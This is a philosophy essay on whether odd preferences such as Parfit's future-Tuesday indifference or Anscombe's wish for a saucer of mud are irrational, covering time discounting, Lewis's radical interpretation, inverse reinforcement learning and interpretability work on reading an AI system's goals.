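Let p(d) be the amount of pain on day d, and w(d) the weight he gives it today. He prefers whichever future has the lowest value of

Σ w(d) · p(d),

summed over today and all the days to come, with pleasure counting as negative pain. The weight is 0 if d is a future Tuesday and 1 otherwise. If we take his utility to be minus this sum, the proof we used for the paperclip agent shows that he satisfies all four axioms on any given day. Oddly, he would be less coherent if he cared a little more. If he used pain on future Tuesdays only to break ties, he would violate continuity, just as the agent did that put paperclips first and considered people only to break ties.

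But his weights change at midnight. Suppose he is due for an operation on Wednesday that will cause a pain of 1, and a dollar matters as much to him as a pain of 0.1. On Monday a hospital clerk offers to replace it, for a dollar, with a Tuesday operation that will cause a pain of 10. This lowers the sum from 1 to 0, so he pays. On Tuesday morning the Tuesday operation counts for 10 and the Wednesday one for 1, so he pays another dollar to change back. He now has his original operation and two dollars less.

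Foresight protects him from this. If he knows on Monday that he will be able to change back, he also knows that he will do it, so the first dollar would buy him nothing. But the clerk has another scheme, which works only on people with foresight. This time the man is booked for Tuesday, and the clerk plans to offer him a free change to Wednesday when Tuesday comes. On Monday the man wants to keep the Tuesday booking but knows he would accept the change, so he pays the clerk a dollar not to offer it. He could have had the same Tuesday operation for free by keeping his dollar and refusing the change, and on either day he would prefer that to paying for it.

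It is less clear that this makes him irrational. Gustafsson, in arguing for the axioms, stipulates that the trader's preferences stay the same, whereas this man loses money only because his preferences change. If one colleague pays a secretary a dollar to move a meeting from Wednesday to Tuesday, and another pays a dollar to move it back, the secretary makes two dollars but neither colleague is irrational. The man, unlike the colleagues, is one person, and most of us want our plans to last from one day to the next. But Thoma argued about the circular trader that such stability matters only to people who want it, and her point seems at least as good here. A rule against all changes of preference would also make it irrational to outgrow a taste for loud music, knowing in advance that one will.

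### A man who doesn't mind on Tuesday either

Now suppose a hedonist never cares what he feels on a Tuesday, even on the day itself. We can call him the steady hedonist, and the first one the changeable hedonist. On Monday the steady hedonist also pays a dollar to have the operation on Tuesday. On Tuesday he refuses to switch back, because the pain he is about to feel doesn't matter to him. He undergoes a pain of 10 and thinks the switch was worth the dollar.

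The hedonist's ranking of his remaining options never changes as the days pass. Each midnight, the day that has just ended drops out of the sum he minimizes. That day's pain is now the same whatever he does next, so dropping it lowers the sum for every remaining option by the same amount and preserves their order. In effect, he minimizes a single sum over his whole life. If he knows what offers are coming, they cannot lead him to an outcome he ranks below another he could have had.

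A requirement to agree with one's later self therefore excludes the changeable hedonist and allows the steady one. The changeable hedonist could satisfy it equally well by starting to care about future Tuesdays or by ceasing to care about present ones. The requirement is as neutral as the axioms, because exchanging "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" throughout would not change which patterns it excludes.

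### Discounting

More generally, if people add up weighted pains in this way, their rankings stay the same over time exactly when the weights of future days keep the same proportions to one another. Exponential discounting, which economists often assume, has this property. It gives a pain n days away the weight δⁿ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, each day weighs nine tenths as much as the day before it, however close the two days are to the present.

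Under hyperbolic discounting, a preference can reverse as time passes. The weight given to a pain n days away falls steeply at first and then levels off, as in 1/(1 + n). Suppose someone with these weights must have a pain of 2 on one day or a pain of 3 on the next. Ten days ahead, the first counts for 2/11, or about 0.18, and the second for 3/12, or 0.25, so she chooses the first. When the day arrives, the first counts for 2 and the second for only 3/2, so she puts it off. An exponential discounter with a δ of 0.9 chooses the earlier pain at both times, because the later one always counts for 3 · 0.9 = 2.7 for every 2 she gives the earlier one.

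Parfit, in *Rationality and Time*, thinks that most of us discount the near future more steeply. For example, he resolves to wrench a plaster off his leg in five minutes, but when the moment comes he eases it off hair by hair. *Reasons and Persons* adds a cruder, imaginary bias. A man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Two months later both ordeals fall within the year, and he wishes he had chosen the shorter one.

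| Person | Weight of a pain n days ahead | Does the ranking change as days pass? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changeable hedonist | 0 on future Tuesdays, otherwise 1 | Yes |
| Steady hedonist | 0 on all Tuesdays, otherwise 1 | No |
| Exponential discounter | δⁿ | No |
| Hyperbolic discounter | 1/(1 + n) | Yes |
| Man biased towards the next year | 1 within a year, 1/2 after that | Yes |

The last column puts strange and ordinary people in the same groups. The person who dithers over a plaster is grouped with the changeable hedonist, and the steady hedonist is grouped with the well-behaved investor of economics textbooks. Stable preferences can also be imprudent. An exponential discounter with a δ of 1/2 is perfectly consistent, but she gives a pain ten days away less than a thousandth of the weight of a pain today, so she would accept a pain of 1,000 then to avoid a pain of 1 now.

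### Parfit's case against subjectivism

Parfit's own argument, which does not involve the exploiting clerk, is against the view that people's reasons depend on what they want. Kirchin (2017), in *Reading Parfit*, explains that subjectivists think what we have most reason to do depends solely on our desires and aims, perhaps after we have considered the facts more carefully, while objectivists think it depends solely on the facts.

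The hedonist knows the relevant facts and is thinking clearly. He prefers agony on Tuesday to a mild pain on Wednesday only because the agony will be on a Tuesday. According to the argument, that is no reason to prefer it, and preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational. A desire can therefore be irrational without resting on any mistake. A subjectivist, who derives the man's reasons only from his desires, has to say that he has most reason to choose the agony.

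A subjectivist might answer that nobody who was thinking clearly could have such a preference. Parfit replies that if this is true by definition, the subjectivist has already built a judgment about which desires are irrational into the meaning of "thinking clearly". If it is a prediction about people, it may be wrong. Even if it is right, a complete theory of rationality ought to explain what is wrong with the desire instead of assuming that nobody will have it.

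Parfit uses "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, and he treats irrationality as a matter of degree. He sees nothing irrational in wanting parsley on the moon, and he thinks hating the sound of squeaking chalk can't be irrational. Someone who chooses the worse of two pains may have a good explanation, such as penance or a wish to toughen himself. The hedonist has no such explanation. He can't call his indifference a matter of taste either, because pain on a Tuesday feels to him just like pain on any other day.

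Parfit compares indifference to future Tuesdays with the bias towards the next year and with a third imaginary pattern, Within-a-Mile Altruism, to show that the fault is not peculiar to an absurd example. A man cares greatly about everyone within a mile of his home and very little about anyone further away. He gives generously after a flood three quarters of a mile away and nothing after one at a mile and a quarter. He really does care less about the people beyond the limit, and did not adopt it to control his giving. Parfit does not think that caring more about one's own community is irrational, and he says that caring about nobody else, though deplorable, may not be irrational either. He objects that a man who cares about strangers should not care so much less about one of them because of a few yards. In each case the concern depends on a purely positional property and "draws an arbitrary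 line".

### Imagining the man in full

Sharon Street defended the hedonist in a 2009 paper. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, lists her among the philosophers who think only our current desires give us reasons. A commenter on the blog exapologist (2013) reports that she calls people like the hedonist "ideally coherent eccentrics". She asks in detail what such a person would be like. She thinks that once we picture him clearly, he no longer seems so obviously irrational.

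Richard Yetter Chappell sets out Street's argument and answers it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street distinguishes two ways of filling in the story, which correspond to our two hedonists. If the man's preferences change at midnight, he spends Wednesday to Monday arranging to suffer on Tuesday, then spends Tuesday trying to undo those arrangements. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. Part of what troubles us may then be that the man he is on other days mistreats the man he is on Tuesday, which would be a moral complaint rather than one about rationality.

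The man might instead remain indifferent while the pain is going on. In Street's version of this case, he feels the pain of the operation but is calm about it, like a monk walking over hot coals. She imagines a person called Indy, who evolved in some strange way so that pain stops bothering him at regular intervals, which happen to fall on Tuesdays. It seems sensible for Indy to schedule his operations for those days.

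Chappell agrees that Indy is sensible, but denies that he is indifferent to Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he no longer minded his pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. His experience is different on Tuesdays, which could explain his preference. Under the weighted sum, a man who gives no weight to a pain of 10 makes the same choices as a man who gives full weight to a pain of 0. A similar difficulty arose with the agent who might value money in dollars or in yen.

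On Chappell's own reading, Indy's psychology, including how he experiences pain, is the same every day, and his preferences refer to Tuesday as such. If he mistakenly thinks it is Wednesday, Tuesday's pain is as agonizing as any other. We then offer him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. The Tuesday suffering would come from a machine that, if necessary, also makes him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the pain. Indy can sanely choose Wednesday, but then he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

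This is a good reply to the claim that we stop sensing something wrong with the man once we picture him vividly, because we stopped only when the picture left out his suffering. But Street could accept that a true eccentric would choose Tuesday and still deny that he is irrational, and Chappell could answer her only with the intuition that something is wrong with him. The man Chappell describes may satisfy every axiom and never change his mind. A subjectivist can find him weird and be glad not to be him without contradicting herself.

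### Treating like cases alike

If arbitrariness were a structural fault, a defender of neutrality could condemn the hedonist without saying anything about whether pain itself is worth avoiding. Chappell (2021) suggests in *Parfit's Ethics* that there is some rational pressure to treat like cases alike, which might make arbitrariness such a fault. If pain is worth avoiding on other days, and it feels no different on Tuesdays, we ought to regard pain on Tuesdays as worth avoiding too. Because this requirement governs combinations of desires, a subjectivist could accept it and still hold that any single desire might be rational when combined with suitable other desires.

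The problem with requiring the steady hedonist to treat like cases alike is that he doesn't think pain on Tuesday and pain on Wednesday are like cases. If we let him decide which differences count, as Dreier let Maurice decide, he already meets the requirement. If we decide for him, we need a view about which differences are worth caring about, and so we again rely on one of Broome's requirements of indifference.

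We could try to avoid choosing which differences matter by telling people to ignore every difference that doesn't affect how a pain feels. But then it would also be irrational for me to care more about my own toothache than about yours when both feel equally bad. Parfit makes this point against the theory that rationality is self-interest. Its supporters often dismiss the timing of a pain because it doesn't affect how bad the pain is, but neither does the identity of the person who feels it. In an online discussion of the example, someone objected to Chappell that if the rule were simply to make as few distinctions as possible, the person who best followed it would be indifferent between all outcomes. Chappell answered that what matters is which distinctions have real normative significance. That seems right, but it means that the requirement is not purely formal.

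Some hedonists with this indifference would have a structural fault, depending on what else they believe. Suppose the man believes that the way a pain feels is always a sufficient reason to avoid it. This belief conflicts with his indifference, and we can see the conflict without deciding whether the belief is true. But he could remove the conflict by giving up the belief, for example by coming to think that the way a pain feels matters every day except Tuesday.

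Chappell also argues that the hedonist needs more than consistent desires. The hedonist could treat all days alike by becoming indifferent to agony on every one of them. That would remove the arbitrary distinction between Tuesdays and other days, but it would make him worse. To improve, he has to respond to pain as it merits. For someone who shares Parfit's verdict on the hedonist, the fault therefore lies in the content of his desires. This is compatible with content neutrality, which concerns only coherence, but someone who accepts content neutrality can't also use coherence to explain what is wrong with him.

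### Whether future reasons count now

Parfit returned to the subject in *On What Matters* (2011) with a simpler case, in which someone doesn't care about future agony on any day. He thought that we all obviously have a reason to want to avoid future agony, but that subjectivists could not say this about a person who happened not to care. David Sobel tried to show that they could by proposing that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to make it easier to get.

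Sobel's principle works well for the changeable hedonist. On Tuesday he will want the pain to stop, so he will have a reason to avoid it, and therefore he has one on Monday. The principle is formal, like the requirement to agree with one's later self, but it gives his Tuesday desires priority over his Monday ones. For the steady hedonist, the result depends on whether he dislikes the pain during the operation, because Sobel counts disliking a sensation as a kind of desire. If Indy really doesn't mind the pain, he will have no reason on Tuesday that could transfer to Monday. The man in Chappell's machine intensely dislikes what he feels, so he will have such a reason, whatever he prefers on reflection about Tuesdays.

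Shemmer, a subjectivist who rejects the principle, objects that Sobel's defence of it is circular. Sobel says that following the principle serves our concerns, but this assumes that concerns we don't yet have should count among them, which is the point in dispute. Suppose you will one day lose your intellectual interests and live only to get rich, a life that doesn't attract you now. The principle implies that you should start working towards that fortune today. Shemmer thinks future reasons bear on only some present decisions, depending on how far we are justified in keeping our attitudes to the future stable.

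Chappell objects that Sobel's principle gives the right answer for the wrong reason. It implies that the hedonist should avoid Tuesday's agony because he will want to avoid it. If he were going to want agony on Tuesday, without enjoying it at all, the principle would imply that he should arrange some. This objection will persuade only people who already think a desire to avoid agony has better grounds than a desire for it, but it does show that the principle is neutral about the content of desires.

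### Sooner, later and already over

The hedonist's bias is imaginary, but two real ones resemble it. *Future bias in action* describes near-biased people as preferring to have good events "in one's near future rather than one's far future" and bad events in the far future. According to *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future*, people are future-biased if they tend to prefer good events to be in their future and bad events in their past.

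Parfit's example of a near-biased person is Proximus, who knowingly postpones pains even though this makes them worse, and has no regrets. The best objection to him is that a pain hurts just as much when it is further off. But Parfit thinks that anyone who relies on this objection must also condemn future bias, and he uses an example to show how hard that is. You wake up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either you had an operation yesterday, with ten hours of agony, or you will have one later today, with one hour of agony. The nurse goes to find out which. Most people would hope they had already had the ten-hour operation, because the pain would be over.

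Parfit argues that our inability to change the past doesn't justify future bias, because we also dread pains we can't prevent. A prisoner who is certain to be tortured this afternoon doesn't feel as he would if the torture were already over. Parfit also describes an imaginary man, Timeless, who is as distressed to learn that he once had a month of agony as he would be to learn that one was coming. Parfit thinks we would be better off like Timeless, because we could look back on good things with as much pleasure as we now look forward to them. But he doesn't conclude from this that future bias is irrational, just as grief isn't irrational because it makes us unhappy.

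In our notation, a future-biased person gives past pains a weight of 0. On Monday she would choose one hour of pain on Thursday over ten hours on Tuesday. On Wednesday she would rather have had the ten hours. Her ranking of complete histories has reversed, but she can't change the past, so the reversal usually doesn't leave her worse off.

It can cost her something if she also dislikes risk. Suppose a coin toss has assigned her to one of two treatments, and drugs prevent her from finding out which. The first involves four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, the second only three hours on Thursday. Her disutility is the square of the number of hours still to come, and a dollar matters very little to her. On Monday she can pay a dollar to make Thursday's pain half an hour shorter under the first treatment and half an hour longer under the second. This lowers her expected disutility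 from

1/2 · 5² + 1/2 · 3² = 17 to 1/2 · 4.5² + 1/2 · 3.5² = 16.25,

so she pays. By Wednesday, Tuesday's pain no longer counts, and undoing the change lowers the figure from

1/2 · 0.5² + 1/2 · 3.5² = 6.25 to 1/2 · 1² + 1/2 · 3² = 5.

She pays another dollar and is back where she began. She could avoid this by looking ahead, as the hedonist did in the first scheme. She is much more like the rest of us than he is, but if the scheme proves him irrational, it is hard to see why it doesn't prove the same of her.

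Many philosophers regard future bias as permissible or even required, while others argue that it is a mistake, and some say it is neither rational nor irrational. One argument against it relied on the psychological claim that people are biased only about their own pleasures and pains, and are neutral about other people's and about events that are not sensations. Critics inferred that the bias was an evolved shortcut that we drop when we think more carefully. But *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future* denies these asymmetries. It treats the kind of event, whom it happens to, and whether it is good or bad as separate influences, none of which determines whether people are biased. If that is correct, the critics need a different argument.

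Hardly anyone defends the hedonist, some people defend Proximus, most would share the hospital patient's hope, and nearly everyone allows us to care more about our own pain than a stranger's. In all four cases, the weight given to a pain depends on its position (its date, its distance from now, or whose life it falls in) and not on how it feels. Because the four attitudes share this form, a purely formal requirement could not rule out the first and allow the last. People who disagree about near and future bias disagree about which positions matter.

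### Would a cleverer man stop?

In 2023 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum used the hedonist to argue against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He argued that a fully rational hedonist would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would start to care about pain on Tuesdays. In the same way, he claimed, a machine far more intelligent than any human would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goals. His argument assumed that there are objective facts about what is worth pursuing, which he thought about 85 percent likely. He concluded that the orthogonality thesis had a probability of around one half.

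Critics replied that he had misunderstood what is wrong with the hedonist. The hedonist already knows that the day makes no difference to the pain, so he would learn nothing relevant by becoming more intelligent. Parfit used the example to show that subjectivism is false, not to predict what intelligent people will want. Anyone who assumes that a sufficiently intelligent agent would also be rational in Parfit's sense is already assuming that the orthogonality thesis is false.

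One critic agreed with Parfit that the hedonist's preference is crazy but still accepted Bostrom's thesis. He thought that careful reasoning makes a set of attitudes more coherent, but that many sets are coherent. Nothing about the correct set, in his view, would let someone who holds a different one recognize it as correct. The contributor answered that reasoning also lets us grasp new truths, and that a mind able to discover mathematical facts should be able to discover facts about value. Bostrom answers that the hedonist could still be an excellent planner.

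If anything, the example as Parfit tells it supports Bostrom, since it describes a man who understands everything relevant and doesn't care. Nobody has met such a mind, and the contributor could say that none would ever exist, but natural selection would explain the absence. An animal that took no precautions against anything due to happen on a Tuesday would probably die soon, however well it reasoned.

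## The wish for a saucer of mud, and how strange desires are ascribed

Parfit could stipulate what his hedonist wants, but we have to work out what real people and machines want, and some desires may be too strange to ascribe to anyone. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives the standard example of a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what for, he says he just wants it. He doesn't find mud beautiful or soothing, and he can't name anything else good about having some. He may have a strange desire, or he may have no desire that we can identify. If he has none, then there is something nobody can want for its own sake, even though no axiom forbids it.

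### What having the mud would amount to

Anscombe took the second view. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her as saying that a man must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". He may be mistaken about the thing, but what he sees in it has to be one of the many forms of good. Someone who wants mud because he thinks it will cure his rheumatism meets this condition, even if it won't. Once he tells us this, we don't need to keep asking why he wants the mud. If he can't name any good he sees in it, Anscombe thought, he has deprived the word "want" of its sense. She denied that the only problem with such wishes is that they are unusual.

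Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, traces much of the puzzle to grammar. A man who says he wants a fish wants to eat one if he is in a restaurant, and to catch one if he is sitting on a river bank with a rod. We fill in the missing verb because we know what people usually do with fish. Saucers of mud have no usual use that we know of, so we can't tell what would satisfy a man who says he wants one. If he says he wants somebody to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands, we know what he wants, and that is why we find him weird. Lenman thinks Anscombe confuses not understanding why anyone would want a thing with not understanding what the person wants. Only the second would make the wish nonsense, and the man can clear it up by spelling out his wish.

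This is a good answer to the charge of nonsense, but it doesn't establish that the man has the desire, since a sentence ascribing it to him could be clear and still false.

Lenman also discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who wants to turn radios on. He doesn't want to listen to them, and he doesn't mind if they aren't tuned to a station. Quinn objected that a bare urge like this involves no evaluation of turning radios on. Lenman replies that we shouldn't look for evaluation in a single desire. Suppose a man turns on the radio because he expects to enjoy the music, doesn't want to look back on a life without pleasure, and knows that other people avoid joyless company. His action makes sense because this desire fits with his others. On this view, things count as desirable because people stably want them, and the wish for mud puzzles us because it connects with nothing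 else the person who has it wants. Lenman allows that a creature might have only one desire, to go on eating plankton, but he doubts that it would ever form the concept of a reason.

### Starting from nothing with Karl

To decide whether the man wants mud, we need to know what makes it correct to ascribe a desire to anyone. In 1973, Donald Davidson named the most general form of this problem radical interpretation. Lewis (1974) replied in *Radical interpretation* by imagining that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing yet about his beliefs, his desires or what his words mean. We have to work these out from the physical facts. Asking Karl won't help at the start, because we don't know what his answers mean.

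We might hope that coherence would do most of the work. We could look for probabilities and utilities on which Karl's actions maximize expected utility, and conclude that these are his beliefs and desires. The trouble is that too many of them fit. Suppose Karl pays ten dollars a month to a charity that promises to deliver soup to a distant town. Here are two interpretations:

| Interpretation | Chance that soup arrives | Chance that mud arrives | Utility of soup | Utility of mud | Expected utility of paying |
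| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Bizarre | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

If keeping the money has a utility of 5 on both interpretations, Karl should pay on both. On the second, he wants the townspeople to receive saucers of mud and thinks the charity will send them.

Watching Karl for longer may not settle the matter. Suppose he reads a critical newspaper report about the charity and stops paying. On the ordinary interpretation, his confidence that soup will arrive has fallen to 0.4 because of the report, so paying is worth only 4. On the bizarre one, the report has had the same effect on his confidence that mud will arrive, and paying is again worth 4.

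We can construct rivals like this systematically by taking two possible worlds in which Karl perceives and does the same things, but which differ in some way he never observes, and giving each world the other's probability and utility. The expected utility of an action, given some evidence, is the sum of P(w) · U(w) over the worlds where he has that evidence and performs that action, divided by the total probability of those worlds. The swap only reorders the terms in both sums, so the same actions maximize expected utility under both interpretations, whatever Karl learns. Elliott reports in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis argued in 1983 for the same conclusion, that quite different interpretations can fit a person equally well.

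We created the paperclip agent through a similar exchange, but it behaved differently from the philanthropist because we relabelled only what it wanted. With Karl we also relabel what he expects, and his behaviour stays the same. This leaves us knowing less than in the dollars and yen case, where we knew how the agent ranked consequences within each state. We don't know how Karl ranks them because we don't know what he thinks he is choosing between.

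### Rationalization, charity and natural contents

Lewis's solution relied on principles of interpretation, two of which matter most here. The first, rationalization, says that the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they should make that a good thing from his point of view. Lewis spelled this out as maximizing expected utility, so the soup and mud interpretations both satisfy it.

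According to the principle of charity, we should ascribe to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have. Lewis, as quoted by Elliott, suggests that there should be a common way of learning from evidence that would lead us to roughly our beliefs, given our experiences, and Karl to roughly his, given his. There should also be a common set of basic values that would produce roughly our desires, given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's, given his. Karl doesn't have to agree with us, since he may have had very different experiences. The mud interpretation meets neither condition. If the charity sends him photographs of people eating soup, then on that interpretation Karl has to treat them as evidence of mud, and he has to want mud for these people when nobody else would.

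Lewis reorganized the theory in 1983 to put principles of fit first. These connect mental states with their typical causes and effects. An intention to raise one's hand, for example, should typically make the hand go up. Where several interpretations fit equally well, principles of humanity favour those that ascribe reasonable beliefs and desires.

One of these principles favours natural contents over gerrymandered ones. Philosophers call a thing "grue" if somebody examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but a person who expects emeralds that nobody examines before that date to be grue expects them to be blue. Lewis thought we should not interpret people as having expectations like this without special reason. The same goes for desires. His example was wanting a long life unless one was born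 on a Monday, and in that case wanting a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Someone who knows she was born on a Sunday will look after her health in the same way whether she has this desire or simply wants a long life. Her behaviour fits both desires equally well, so we ascribe the simpler one.

The future-Tuesday hedonist's desire is gerrymandered too, but his behaviour gives us a reason to ascribe it. A plain wish to avoid pain doesn't explain why he books the more painful operation for a Tuesday. Before we accept Parfit's description, we should rule out ordinary explanations, such as that he trusts the surgeon who works on Tuesdays, which we could test by changing the rota. If he keeps choosing Tuesdays after we have ruled out all of these, we have good evidence that he has the strange desire.

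Davidson gave charity an even larger role. His interpreter knows only how people behave, and she has to find most of their beliefs true and reasonably consistent by her own standards, because otherwise she has no reason to think she has understood them. According to Elliott, Davidson thought that having certain beliefs and desires is nothing more than being someone to whom an interpreter following these principles would ascribe them. Lewis, by contrast, thought of beliefs and desires as inner states that cause behaviour, and his principles describe the roles we ordinarily take these states to play. So Karl could have a desire that nobody would ever ascribe to him on the basis of his behaviour, if he is in a state that plays the role of that desire in human beings generally.

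### What Lewis thought about wanting mud

Lewis returned to Anscombe's example in 1994. He wrote that everyday psychology sets "presumptive limits" on our basic desires, and that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". By a bedrock craving he meant a desire that doesn't depend on wanting anything else. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because enough evidence should overcome a presumptive limit, but "unintelligible" suggests that no amount would.

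The first reading fits better with the rest of Lewis's theory. In 1983 he called these presumptions defeasible, and Elliott thinks the principles of humanity serve mainly to break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. The principles also concern human beings, such as Karl, and Elliott has no doubt that Lewis would have let Martians have different basic desires.

Elliott also points out that Lewis warned against rationalizing people too much. Everyday psychology includes the knowledge that people make mistakes and take shortcuts, so it requires them to be only roughly rational. Karl needs some coherence to have beliefs and desires at all, but he can still violate the axioms. According to Elliott, many commentators misread Lewis as saying that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the person as rational as possible, which would make it hard for anyone to be incoherent.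 We would have to say that the dean's candidate enjoyed haggling, and that people who make Allais's choices dread regret, whenever this made them coherent. Whether they really enjoyed or dreaded these things would no longer be a separate question.

Rationalization and charity apply together, and they cover what Karl would have done if his evidence had been different. It is a misreading to treat them as separate tests, one of his behaviour and the other of his evidence, because neither would then cover those other cases. A man who has never met a clown can still fear clowns, because he would run away if he saw one. In the same way, we learn more about whether Anscombe's man wants a saucer of mud from what he would do in other circumstances than from watching him accept one. We could ask whether he would cross a muddy field to get it, or still want it if we told him it was chocolate. If he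 walks past puddles every day without interest and refuses the saucer when we offer it, he probably never wanted it.

### Why a representation theorem can't replace charity

Even if we knew a coherent person's preferences, we might still need charity to work out what she believes and wants. Savage's theorem would give us probabilities and utilities for her, but Meacham and Weisberg object in *Rejecting Representationalism* that the theorem only tells us how we can represent an agent. We can represent something as what it isn't, as when we represent a cash machine as a human bank teller who never gets tired.

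Their example is Sherlock Holmes. Suppose his preferences satisfy the axioms, and his beliefs and desires are the ones the theorem assigns to him. If he then took on the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but kept the same preferences, the theorem would still assign him the old probabilities and utilities, which would no longer describe what he believes or wants.

One might reply that this is impossible, because changing his beliefs and desires would have to change his preferences. Meacham and Weisberg ask whether this is an empirical claim or a matter of definition. There is a lot of evidence against the empirical claim. Some people drive three extra miles for petrol that costs ten cents less per gallon, and spend more on the extra driving than they save. Many will cross town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could explain this by adding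 a love of bargains to their utilities. But if we do this for every impulse and habit, utility goes from measuring what people want to measuring everything that moves them, including the things that stop them from getting what they want.

If the link is a matter of definition, nobody can refute it, but then we need a reason to care about the quantities it defines. The advice to maximize utility would also be redundant, as it is on the constructivist reading of utility. Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of fine whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. If we require only that he behave like some coherent agent, he has done nothing wrong, because a coherent puritan might do the same.

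This argument is much stronger against realists who rely on the theorem than against constructivists, who can accept the definition. But constructivists can't use the theorem to show that a person could want absolutely anything, because it shows only that a coherent set of preferences can include a preference for pouring whisky away.

The preferences we feed into the theorem are also less easy to observe than they look. We might try to discover whether someone prefers one option to another by offering her only those two. Elliott explains why this can fail. Karl is cycling along a two-lane path, and another cyclist is coming towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes. His second choice is to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and his third is to stop. Suppose carrying on is worth 9 if the other cyclist goes round him and −91 if they collide, while stopping is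 worth 5. If Karl is 99 percent sure that the other cyclist will go round him, carrying on is worth

0.99 · 9 − 0.01 · 91 = 8.

To test this preference, we block the other lane. But Karl may then think that the other cyclist can't change lanes easily either. If his confidence falls to 90 percent, carrying on is worth

0.9 · 9 − 0.1 · 91 = −1,

so he stops. His choice between the two remaining options is the opposite of the preference we were trying to discover, because taking away the first option gave him new information.

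Some critics think Lewis depended on a representation theorem. Elliott replies that Lewis never said preferences alone determine what someone believes and wants. Lewis also used the person's evidence and the presumption that people have reasonable attitudes.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Researchers in machine learning met the same problem when they tried to build systems that infer what people want by watching them, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. The system looks for a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents the person's desires. Early methods assumed that people choose the best action, or at least that their mistakes are random. But people make systematic mistakes, so the system has to discover how they plan as well as what they want.

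In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the link between a person's reward function and her behaviour a planner. It includes her skill at reaching her ends and all her biases. They assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and prove that any reward function is compatible with this behaviour. Their one-line proof pairs an arbitrary reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour.

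Scientists usually deal with an excess of possible explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that it doesn't help. Three absurd explanations are about as short as any could be:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner simply lists what she does.
- She wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, and chooses each one for that reason.
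- She hates performing exactly those actions, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these contain hardly anything else. The second is essentially Shah's construction for the twitching robot. The third follows a general pattern. Reversing both the rewards and the planner in any sensible explanation gives another of about the same length, in which the person hates everything we thought she loved.

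Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't claim to prove, that a sensible explanation of human behaviour would be more complicated than the absurd ones. It would have to include exactly how biased people are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Cultures also differ on which behaviour they judge to be a mistake, and one person's judgments can change with how someone asks the question. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which she can't learn from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

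Lewis's principle of rationalization excludes the woman who hates everything she does, because her desires give her reasons against all of it. It doesn't exclude the other two. If someone is indifferent to everything, whatever she does is at least as good, by her standards, as the alternatives. And someone who wants only to make exactly the movements she makes always gets what she wants. Excluding these two requires a presumption about what people want, such as charity or a preference for natural contents. An interpreter who was completely neutral about content couldn't make such a presumption, and so would have no reason to think that anyone wanted soup.

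### Looking inside

Evidence about how a person reaches her decisions can sometimes distinguish between desires that explain her behavior equally well. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. She will lose only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to attract Bob by letting him win a large sum, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose.

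Suppose we can read the program that Alice follows, and it is one of two. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The first is a program for someone who wants money, the second for someone who wants Bob. But we can tell this only if we know that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning is her estimate of that chance, and human brains have no such labels.

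Artificial neural networks have no labels of this kind either, but researchers can examine all their internal activity and run them again under altered conditions. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes interpreting them much as Lewis interpreted Karl, but starting from facts about a network's computations and any relevant facts about its surroundings instead of the physical facts. He wants researchers to build a "thought logging" system that would list an AI system's beliefs and goals as they change over time. For a chess program, an entry might record the goal of winning and a judgment that a certain move has an 80 percent chance of achieving it.

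Knowing which concepts are active in a network is not enough to establish what the network wants. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the network may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A network that represents a war may be predicting it or aiming at it. A researcher who found that some pattern of activity stood for mud would not yet know whether the network wanted mud.

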